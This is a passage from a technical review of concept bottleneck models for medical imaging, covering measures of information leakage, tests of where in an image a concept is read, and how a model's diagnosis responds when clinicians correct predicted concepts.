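One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then measure how much better the second predicts the output. In tests on artificial data, the estimates generally fell as leakage decreased. However, they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for actual leakage.

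In the knee example this measure is zero, because the two true findings already determine whether a knee is abnormal. The measure detects information from outside the set of concepts, whereas CTL detects when a single value does not represent the concept it is named after. A doctor who reads the concepts one at a time needs CTL even when the set is complete.

There is also disagreement about whether hard models can leak. The earlier lung nodule example shows that they can in principle. An encoder that predicts "spiculated" for every malignant nodule and no others provides 1 bit about malignancy, while true spiculation provides 0.40 bits. The encoder's CTL is therefore 0.60, although it outputs only zeros and ones. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models cannot leak, because the encoder trains without the output and the head receives only 0 or 1. In their experiments, the scores of hard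 models were indeed close to zero.

### How well the scores predict a model's behaviour

Parisini and colleagues checked their leakage scores against an independent sign of leakage. They gave each model's head the true concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a new head trained on true concepts from the start. This shortfall shows how much the original head had come to depend on something other than the true concepts. They then calculated how strongly each leakage score correlated with the shortfall across models with different settings.

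The main earlier measure was the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS). To compute it, a developer trains small networks to predict each true concept from the representation of each of the other concepts, and compares the results with how well the true concepts predict one another. The score does not measure how much information the representations contain about the output.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
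| Six artificial datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

In the figures reported by Parisini and colleagues, CTL beat OIS on all eight datasets but ICL did so on only five, although they write that both new scores beat it on every dataset. The weakest results came from the only medical task, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. CTL's correlation of 0.49 means that it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall, which is too little to justify using an individual model clinically. OIS also had faults that the correlations do not show. It was well above zero for hard models, and it varied so much between repeated runs that it often could not distinguish a leaky model from a clean one.

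### Simpler tests

A developer can also look for leakage without estimating mutual information.

| Test | Sign of leakage | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model whose only concept is irrelevant to the output, such as left or right knee | The output is more accurate than chance | How much the finished model leaks |
| Shuffle the concept labels among patients and retrain | The output is more accurate than chance | How much the finished model leaks |
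| Give the finished model's head true concepts instead of predicted ones | The output becomes less accurate | Extra information that survives the replacement |
| Predict some other fact, such as age, from the true concepts, with and without the model's representation | The representation improves the prediction | Any fact that nobody thought to test |

The first two tests rest on the idea that a model that uses only the concepts can do no better than chance if the concept labels have no connection with the output. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the labels for a task of sorting photographs into 100 categories, where chance accuracy is 1%. A hard model scored 1%, and a model that represents dependencies between concepts scored 5%. A "label-free" model, which learns its concepts from CLIP's ratings and passes continuous scores to the head, reached 65.3%, about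 the same as with the correct labels, so its accuracy was not evidence that it used the concepts. Tapli and colleagues found the same with random concept names.

Replacing predicted concepts with true ones tests whether a trained model uses information beyond the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models on images of simple 3D shapes, one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and output correctly, with a concept AUC of 1. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the first model's accuracy remained perfect, but the second's fell to about 33%. The thresholded concepts had not changed, so the second model's head must have been using the exact predicted values.

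Such a fall in accuracy is strong evidence of leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat it as certain proof, but a head trained on values between 0.1 and 0.9 may also respond badly to exact zeros and ones. Stable or rising accuracy is weaker evidence that there is no leakage. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects the "present" or "absent" vector, and either one can still hold information about the output.

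### Why models leak

Weak concept supervision is the most direct cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they raised $\lambda$, the weight on concept supervision, but levelled off above zero. On one artificial task, only three of five models reached 90% output accuracy once $\lambda$ was 10 or more. On another task, leakage rose again at very high values.

Leakage can improve a model's accuracy more when concepts are missing. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. For skin lesions, the accuracy possible from true concepts fell from 99.9% to 84.0% when 8 of the 18 concepts were left out. With weak concept supervision, however, the models' output accuracy hardly changed because leakage made up the difference, so a developer who looks only at final accuracy would not notice that concepts were missing.

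A head that is too simple has a similar effect. Suppose the output should be "yes" when exactly one of two findings is present. No weighted sum of zeros and ones, compared with a threshold, can compute this, but an encoder can get around the limit by adjusting its values:

| Findings present | Predicted values | Sum | Output if the sum must exceed 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
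| One | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

Every concept is on the correct side of 0.5 and every output is right, but each concept's value now depends on the other finding. When Parisini and colleagues paired a linear head with a task meant to be too complex for it, they detected more leakage in seven of nine comparisons. One of their three tasks is a doubtful case because its rule amounts to "the third concept and at least one of the other two", which a weighted sum can compute.

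The last cause is a representation that can hold more information than the concept needs. Logits leaked more than probabilities, even at the best setting of $\lambda$. Concept embedding models were worse in one respect, because stronger supervision increased the information that each vector held about the other concepts. Training these models also includes simulated corrections, which can lead the encoder to put more information about the output into whichever vector matches the true concept. A correction then improves the output partly because the correct vector contains this extra information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect, which they call alignment leakage, on two of five datasets.

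Leakage may also be worse for concepts that a model predicts poorly. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort illustrated news articles by topic, and the concepts it predicted worst leaked the most about the topic. They propose a more flexible head and a training penalty based on CTL. The penalty applies when a predicted concept has more or less information about the output than the true one. Because it compares only the amount of information, it would not penalize a different concept that was equally informative.

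### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training requires only that a concept be recoverable from its representation, so a representation containing the entire image would qualify. They also require that the representation $Z_j$ contain no further information about the image $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known, so training should make $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$ as small as possible.

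For yes-or-no concepts, the method sets a target $t_j$ of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Apart from constant factors, the loss is

$$L = L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the encoder's value before noise, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each term. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. If two patients with bone spurs have values of 2.9 and 3.1, the noise drowns out the difference, so the head can learn little from it. The gap between 3 and −3 remains easy to detect.

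The researchers tested the method by withholding some known image features from the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these features the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with one that uses the strongest version of the penalty.

| Dataset | Leftover information | Concept accuracy | Output accuracy |
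|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 96.3% → 95.8% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 98.1% → 97.6% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On the simple images, the penalty removed all the leftover information and most of the output accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect, because the concepts never contained enough information for the task. The standard model's near-perfect accuracy had come from information outside the concepts. The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed only about a twentieth of the leftover information and still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that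 removing all of it is difficult for such varied images.

A model can predict the output accurately with very little leakage. On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty reduced the leftover information to 2.5%, but output accuracy stayed at 100%, far above the roughly 30% that the concepts support. The representation evidently still encoded the answer, and a test for a few withheld features did not reveal how.

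Standard models also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, the representation reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%, even though orientation did not affect the output. The penalty removed this irrelevant information completely on both sets of simple images. A medical model might retain a patient's age or the make of the scanner even if nothing in its training rewards doing so.

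### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage and stop trying to eliminate it. His argument runs as follows.

1. Real sets of concepts are usually incomplete.
2. If a set is incomplete, the true concepts lack information that the image contains about the output. A model that uses nothing else will be less accurate than the image allows.
3. People will not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability.
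4. A useful model therefore needs some leakage about the output.
5. Leakage need not stop a model from responding properly to corrections, provided that it stays separate from the part a user corrects.
6. By the usual measures, a model with such leakage is no less interpretable than one without.

The fifth premise depends on his definition of benign leakage. He divides the representation of each concept into a part that encodes the concept, $\bar{C}_i$, and a remainder, $R_i$. All the remainders together are $R$. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

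$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

so the remainders supply whatever the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The concept part must contribute as much about the output as the true concept would. Suppose that severity depends on bone spurs, which are a concept, and swelling, which is not. A remainder that encodes swelling meets both conditions. One that encodes severity itself meets only the first, because the bone-spur value then has nothing left to add.

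To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the output when every concept has its true value. For a model with a side path $\psi(x)$, this is

$$L_{int} = L_Y(f(c, \psi(x)), y)$$

He proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency if the head is flexible enough and the concept part is already separate. He has no such proof for localisation, but hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and that using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it a second time elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with this loss and no concept loss. The internal values he had overwritten with true concepts during training came to predict those concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%.

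The evidence for the sixth premise comes from the two models for the incomplete bird task described earlier. The leaky model, which has 500 unnamed values, was far more accurate than the non-leaky one (73.3% against 47.6%), but their mean concept AUCs were almost the same (93.7% and 93.9%). Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

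### What a clinician can learn from a leaky model

These results are good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but a clinician cannot tell from them what a particular prediction is based on.

Concept AUC does not measure how much the 500 unnamed values affect a prediction, because it scores only the 22 named ones. Comparing weights is also weak evidence. If five concepts each have a weight of 2 and a value of 1, they add 10 to a species' score. If 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they add 50, although none of their weights is among the top five. The unnamed values can also be any size, so one with a small weight can still have a large effect.

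The difference in accuracy is more informative. The leaky model was right 25.7 percentage points more often, so at least a third of its correct answers were for birds that the non-leaky model got wrong. Someone looking at the 22 concepts could not tell which answers these were.

A non-leaky model with missing concepts may overlook much of what matters medically, but its output still follows from the values on the screen, and a doctor can see what it has left out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that such a model cannot fully explain its predictions, but this confuses explaining a prediction with explaining the disease. In the biopsy example of Parisini and colleagues, a leaky model might recommend chemotherapy because of hidden signs that the cancer has spread. An oncologist who knows from a scan that it has not spread would find nothing on the screen to correct.

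Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading cues, such as the pacemaker wires in the chest X-rays described earlier, but he considers this a general problem of neural networks. He is right, but this does little to help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis. His experiments used photographs of birds, animals, objects and scenes, so they offer no direct evidence about medical images. He also considers localisation hard to measure and calls for better methods, so a hospital could not currently verify that a model's leakage is benign.

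His approach does have one advantage for clinicians. Because the extra information has its own path, a developer can run the model twice for each patient, once as usual and once with the unnamed values set to their averages. If the diagnosis changes, the screen can warn the doctor that it depends on information the concepts do not show. The warning would not identify that information, but it would show which predictions need independent confirmation. This check is impossible when the same information is mixed into the bone-spur value.

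### Why removing leakage does not supply physical scale

A model without any leakage can still output volumes in the wrong unit. Suppose it divides every true end-diastolic volume by 100, so that 120 becomes 1.2. The result carries exactly as much information about the ejection fraction as the true volume does, so the CTL is zero. It also meets the requirement of Almudévar and colleagues, because it adds no information about the image once the true volume is known. Neither test detects the error, because mutual information does not change when a variable is rescaled.

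A model can also leak information when its concept predictions are accurate. For example, it could report every volume correctly to the nearest millilitre and use the first decimal place to encode the patient's age group, while keeping its error below 1 mL.

The ICL has another problem with continuous physical quantities: it divides by each concept's entropy, which depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from millilitres to litres lowers the entropy by about 10 bits, so the same model could receive a different score.

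For continuous concepts, the method of Almudévar and colleagues pulls each internal value towards three times the reference label, so the scale comes from the label. If the labels are in millilitres, dividing the internal value by three gives a value in millilitres. But if the labels are ratios or standardised scores, the internal values can lack a physical unit even when the model is free of leakage.

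## Where in the image a concept is read

A bone spur grows at the edge of a joint, so an encoder that reports one should depend on the pixels that show that edge. Concept accuracy doesn't show that it does, because the encoder may infer a spur from other findings that usually accompany it. Leakage scores don't show it either, because they measure how much information a concept value carries, not which part of the image it came from. If the encoder inferred the spur from narrowing of the joint space, a radiologist who checks the report by looking at the edge of the joint is checking the wrong evidence.

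In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if nothing outside that region affects its prediction of that concept.

Some concepts can't be tied to a small region of the image. Raman and colleagues set aside global concepts, for which the region is the whole image. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, trained a model with outlines of the relevant parts, but used none for a bird's overall size and shape, or for whether a face looks young. Many medical concepts depend on comparing one part of the image with another. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and they call a breast lesion dark or bright relative to the fat around it.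 An encoder that used only the pixels inside the heart would leave out the width of the chest. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of the image count as evidence for each concept before testing which parts the encoder uses.

### The first saliency maps

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the same knee X-rays and bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. They first gave the knee models one concept at a time. Depending on the concept, the jointly trained model predicted the grade with an error of 0.44 to 0.50, while a head that received the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint model's single concept evidently carried other information as well.

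They then made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences a prediction. The simplest method calculates how much the prediction would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects along a path from a baseline image, such as random noise, to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg, although the models had predicted the concept correctly. Independently trained models had the same problem, so the output loss cannot be the only cause.

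Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that none of the concepts corresponded to anything meaningful in the image. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the saliency maps they show are all of birds. They also suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for concept bottleneck models.

### Labels that permit the wrong region

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the labels were the cause instead. They made images that each showed three playing cards, and treated each card as a concept. When the card combinations varied, 70 to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card, compared with 30 to 40% for a network trained without concept labels. In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards.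 The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so a model could predict either card by recognising the other. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts little of the relevance fell on the correct card.

The results were weaker on the chest X-rays in CheXpert, where Furby and colleagues compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Even for the best concept, an average of just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline.

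Saralajew and colleagues used a bird model that sees only small patches of the image, so they could trace each concept score to the patch that produced it without saliency methods. When they trained it on species labels, the patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Despite the small patches, the model mostly used the head, which is distinctive for each species, to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

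### Four tests and their weaknesses

| Test | Input | Measurement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | A saliency map and an expert's outline | Share of the map, or its peak, inside the outline | The result depends on the saliency method and the size of the outline |
| Mask the region | The image with the finding covered | Change in the concept value | Covering any part of an image can disturb a model |
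| Mask everything else | The image with only the region visible | Whether the prediction survives | The shape of the mask may reveal the answer, or the mask may remove necessary context |
| Insert or remove the finding | An edited image | Whether the concept value follows the edit | The edit may leave traces or change something else |

**Overlap.** Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, calculate the share of positive attribution inside the correct region:

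$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,A^+(p)}{\sum_p A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, and $M(p)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. On photographs of objects with labelled parts, five of six models had concept accuracies of 96 or 97%, but their shares were only between 5 and 10% under all three saliency methods. These shares need a baseline, because a map spread evenly over the whole image would score 5% for a part that covers 5% of the image.

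The choice of method can reverse a ranking. The table gives the shares for three of the models on birds, including the one that Almudévar and colleagues designed to reduce leakage.

| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| Almudévar and colleagues' model | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |

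The last model ranks worst of the three by the first two methods and best by the third. Scores based on the peak of a map can also be lenient. Yan and colleagues count a hit if a 90-pixel square around the peak touches the correct region. This square covers up to 16% of their 224-pixel images, so a peak on a neighbouring part can still count as a hit.

**Masking the region.** When Raman and colleagues blacked out the relevant part of a bird, the standard model's concept values changed by 0.113 on average. Blacking out an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. Masking tests need this control because the first result alone could be mistaken for modest dependence on the right evidence. Using an average colour instead of black gave similar results.

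A concept embedding model changed by 0.035 and 0.034 in the same test. Raman and colleagues recommend such models partly because they were harder to mislead with deliberately chosen changes outside the region. Their masking results do not support the recommendation, since a weak response to every mask is not evidence that the model uses the right part. More worryingly, Saralajew and colleagues found that blurring the relevant part lowered a concept embedding model's concept values by only 0.034 on average but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The predicted species responded to the missing evidence far more than the displayed concepts did.

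A model can also pass a masking test but fail an adversarial one. On simple drawings of triangles and squares, masking the relevant shape changed the standard model's values by 0.500, while masking another shape changed them by only 0.052. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging pixel changes outside the relevant region, they could move a value across its full range, from 0 to 1. Such changes are unlikely to occur by chance, so the masking result is more relevant for ordinary images.

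*Mask of truth* (2024) uses chest X-rays with only the lungs visible or with the lungs removed, and does the same for the optic disc in eye images. It also enlarges the masks step by step, a useful precaution because a hole cut exactly along an organ's edge preserves the organ's shape.

*Comparison of retinal regions-of-interest imaged by OCT* (2023) illustrates the problem using scans for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. One model received the image content of a thin retinal layer, and another received only the layer's silhouette. Their performance did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). This suggests that much of the useful information was in the outline, though it doesn't prove that the models were equally good.

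A worse score after masking is also hard to interpret. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a network trained on unmasked images had the best mean AUC, 79.4%, and tight masks removed more information than loose ones. Unmasked images may have helped because tight masks cut off evidence at the edge of the lungs, or because the full images contained clues such as monitor leads.

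**Inserting or removing the finding** is the most direct test, because the rest of the image stays the same. Alshami and colleagues tested six kinds of model on bird images that Bader and colleagues had altered. The models recognised the new feature in 28 to 34% of images and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50 to 61%. The test is harder to apply in medicine, where a pasted nodule may have a visible seam that an encoder could respond to.

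### Training a model to use the right region

Yan and colleagues used outlines during training to strengthen each concept's signal inside its region and weaken it elsewhere. They also covered regions of the training images and penalised the model unless covering the correct region lowered the concept value more than covering a control region of similar size.

Removing this last penalty changed the peak-location score by at most 1.1 percentage points on any of six datasets, but it greatly weakened the response to masking. Covering the correct region lowered concept values by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations with the penalty, depending on the dataset, and by 0.10 to 0.84 without it. A map can therefore peak in the right place even when the prediction depends only weakly on what is there, because a deep network mixes information from across the image and the features at one position may describe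 something elsewhere.

### A breast ultrasound model with two zones

Outlining every concept separately in medical images would be expensive. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses only one outline per lesion. Its model predicts 16 yes-or-no concepts from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, and uses them to classify the lesion as benign or malignant.

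The researchers derived two zones from each outline. The first is the lesion, slightly enlarged, for concepts about its shape, margin and echo pattern (how bright it appears). The second is a band directly beneath the lesion, for the shadow or brightening that a lesion can cause in the tissue behind it. The band is as tall as the lesion, but at least 10 and at most 50 pixels in a 224-pixel image.

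For each concept, the encoder produces a map of 14 by 14 cells, and the average of the highest quarter of the cells gives the concept's score. If $A$ is the activation map and $Z$ the zone, the loss for one concept is

$$L_{zone} = \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - (\mu_{in} - \mu_{out})\big) + \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in Z} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}\right)$$

where $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ are the average activations inside and outside the zone. The first term requires a higher average inside, and the second requires most of the total activation to be there. Suppose a zone covers 20 of the 196 cells, with an average activation of 0.4 inside and 0.1 outside. The first term is zero, but the many weak cells outside still hold 69% of the activation, so the second term is 0.69. Tonmoy and colleagues average this loss over the concepts and add it, with a weight of 2, to the usual concept and output losses.

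| Measure | Standard concept bottleneck model | Model with zones |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AUC | 0.869 | 0.892 |
| Mean concept AUC | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| Activation inside the lesion zone | 14.9% | 81.5% |
| Peak inside the lesion zone | 21.1% | 91.5% |
| Activation inside the band beneath | 9.9% | 58.5% |
| Peak inside the band beneath | 9.1% | 66.1% |

The AUC improvements are small compared with the variation between test groups: the standard model's diagnostic AUC had a standard deviation of 0.040 across the five groups. The location improvements are large, but the zone loss directly rewards the activation share that the table reports. Masking the lesion would be a more independent test.

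To test how much the quality of the outlines matters, Tonmoy and colleagues also shrank the training outlines by increasing amounts, until the Dice overlap with the originals fell to 0.64, and tested the models against the correct outlines. The share of activation inside the lesion zone rose from 81.5% to about 88% with mild and moderate shrinking, and was still 84.1% with the most severe. The researchers suggest that tighter outlines discourage activation outside the lesion zone. Geometry alone may explain the increase, since a model trained to keep its activation inside a smaller zone will seldom produce activation outside the larger one.

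They also conclude that diagnosis suffers once the overlap falls below about 0.70, but their results show no clear threshold. The mildest shrinking gave the lowest diagnostic AUC, 0.853, and the most severe gave 0.856. Other errors, such as an outline that is shifted or includes a neighbouring structure, might do more harm than shrinking.

### Locating a concept by changing it

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate concepts without outlines or gradients. They train an image generator and an encoder that converts each image into codes from which the generator can rebuild it. The model predicts concepts from these codes. To locate a concept, the researchers shift the codes by several amounts in the direction that strengthens or weakens it, generating a new picture each time. They compare each picture with the unaltered reconstruction,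 keep at most the 5% of pixels that changed most, and mark the pixels kept in at least five pictures.

The concept predictions had a mean F1 of 63% for seven melanoma concepts in skin images, equal to that of a model trained with expert markings of the concepts' locations. For the 14 findings in CheXpert, the mean F1 was 39%, the same as for a standard concept bottleneck model.

The evidence on location is weaker because it consists of example pictures. In these, the marked areas are smaller than those of other methods and differ more between concepts, but the 5% limit makes small areas likely whether or not they are correct. The skin dataset includes expert markings, so measuring how well the marked areas overlap with them would be a better test. The generator can also change features that tend to occur together, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge as a risk of large edits.

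### The right place but the wrong property

Even perfect localisation would not show that a concept represents the finding it is named after. Tonmoy and colleagues assign both margin and echo pattern to the lesion zone, so the zone loss would stay the same if an encoder swapped the maps for "irregular margin" and "dark lesion". Only the concept labels distinguish the two, and they do so poorly if the two findings usually occur together.

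Suppose that 90 of 100 lesions with irregular margins are dark, and 10 of 100 with smooth margins are dark. An encoder that reports "irregular margin" for every dark lesion and no others is right in 180 of 200 cases. All its evidence comes from inside the lesion. The table shows how it would respond to four changes to an image of a dark, irregular lesion.

| Change to the image | Correct response of "irregular margin" | Response of the brightness-based encoder |
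|---|---|---|
| Replace the lesion with normal tissue | Falls | Falls |
| Cover tissue far from the lesion | No change | No change |
| Lighten the lesion but keep its edge | No change | Falls |
| Smooth the edge but keep the brightness | Falls | No change |

The first two changes test location, and the encoder passes both. Only the last two reveal that it measures brightness.

Real models can also be far better at locating a concept than at detecting whether it is present. On bird images, the peaks of Yan and colleagues' maps were close enough to the correct part to count as hits 98.4% of the time. But the model's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with a concept above those without it, was only 32.1%. Noisy labels and rare concepts probably explain some of the difference.

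The pictures that Fang and colleagues generate could help here because they show how the image changes as well as where. If strengthening the concept "irregular margin" makes the lesion darker but leaves its edge smooth, a radiologist can see that the concept has the wrong name.

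## How the output responds when a concept is corrected

Even if an encoder finds an irregular margin in the right place, the head's diagnosis may depend on something else. Masks and saliency maps mostly test the path from the image to the concept. To test the path from the concept to the output, a developer replaces one concept value, holds the others fixed, recomputes the output and compares the change with what the clinical rule requires. This intervention changes nothing else in the model, so any difference in the output must be caused by the replaced value, which a correlation between the concept and the output could not establish.

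### A correction with a known answer

Ejection fraction (EF) suits this test because its formula gives the correct response exactly. Suppose that a model reads 120 mL at the end of diastole and 50 mL at the end of systole, and a cardiologist corrects the end-systolic volume to 60 mL:

$$\frac{120 - 60}{120} = 50\%$$

The EF must fall from 58.3% to 50%, which is 0.83 percentage points for each added millilitre. A head that uses the formula always responds this way. A learned head might lower the EF by only 2 points, or even raise it, and still be accurate on average when nobody corrects the concepts.

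When one volume is corrected, the formula gives a sensible ejection fraction (EF) only if the other volume is in the right unit. When Han and Kim trained their model on EF alone, it predicted end-systolic volumes of 0.6 to 1.4 mL and end-diastolic volumes of 1.6 to 2.0 mL. The table shows the effect of correcting a pair of values from these ranges to a patient's true volumes, 120 mL end-diastolic and 50 mL end-systolic.

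| Correction | End-diastolic volume | End-systolic volume | EF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 mL | 0.75 mL | 58.3% |
| End-diastolic volume only | 120 mL | 0.75 mL | 99.4% |
| End-systolic volume only | 1.8 mL | 50 mL | −2,678% |
| Both | 120 mL | 50 mL | 58.3% |

Han and Kim did not run this test, but the results can be calculated from the formula. The model's EF was right before any correction. If a cardiologist entered a true end-diastolic volume of 120 mL, the model would report an EF of about 99% for both a healthy heart and a failing one, because it never predicts an end-systolic volume above 1.4 mL. Entering both true volumes would make the EF right again, but it would be no evidence about the encoder, because both numbers would come from the cardiologist. The test therefore works only if the developer corrects one value at a time.

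A smaller error of scale is harder to notice. If a model underestimates both volumes by 20%, giving 96 and 40 mL instead of 120 and 50 mL, the EF is still 58.3%. If a cardiologist then corrects only the end-systolic volume to 50 mL, the EF falls to 47.9%, which moves the patient from preserved to mildly reduced EF. The mean absolute error in millilitres would reveal the same fault, but the correction also shows how the fault would affect a patient's classification.

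### Three measures of the response

Researchers usually summarise the effect of many corrections with an intervention curve, which plots the output's error or accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. The curve depends on the order of the corrections. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve a bird classifier's error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. Curves for two models are therefore comparable only if both use the same order.

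Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduce the effect to a single number, intervenability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(\hat{c}), y) - L_Y(f(c'), y)\big]$$

Here $c'$ is the set of concept values after the correction, and the average is over patients and the corrections a user might make. A positive value means corrections reduce the loss on average. If the patient's true volumes are 120 and 60 mL and the model predicts 120 and 50 mL, correcting the end-systolic volume removes an error of 8.3 points, so this patient contributes 8.3 to the average.

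The causal concept effect measures the response to a change in the image. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define it for a yes-or-no concept $C$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(g(x)) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(g(x)) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

The symbol $do$ means setting the concept while leaving everything else in the image unchanged, rather than selecting images that already have it. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 90% of the horizontal bars were red while 90% of the vertical ones were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method based on correlation, gave colour the highest possible importance. *CEBaB* (2022) also defines the effect for an individual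 case, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know about one patient.

Entering a new concept value tests only the head, whereas changing the image tests both the encoder and the head. The image test is stronger, but it is hard to change one concept in an image without changing something else. Goyal and colleagues made these edits with an image generator, which they warn may also fail to separate concepts that usually occur together.

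A large change in the output is not necessarily the correct change. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) treats higher absolute effects as a sign that a model relies more on its concepts, which is reasonable when every concept is relevant. But if a correction raises the end-systolic volume from 50 to 60 mL when the end-diastolic volume is 120 mL, the ejection fraction (EF) should fall by 8.3 percentage points. A fall of 20 points would be as much an error as no change.

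### Corrections in medical tasks

In the knee X-ray task, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the radiologists' readings, in an order they had chosen using separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly less accurate than the others without corrections. Its head had been trained on true concept values, so the corrected values were like its training inputs.

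When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very low weight on the concepts ($\lambda = 0.01$), entering the true concept values slightly increased its error. Replacing the three-layer head with a linear one also made corrections less effective, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and they could not explain why. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this. The test also favours the model because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade, so the corrections supply much of the answer.

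In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of correction using a dataset of 8,854 images from 994 women. The concepts were a lesion's shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and effect on the tissue behind it. For each concept, the encoder predicts the probability that its appearance suggests cancer. When a prediction was on the wrong side of 0.5, a minimal correction raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.51, and a maximal correction raised it to 0.99. The table shows the AUC for cancer.

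| Head | No correction | Minimal correction | Maximal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with a side path | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

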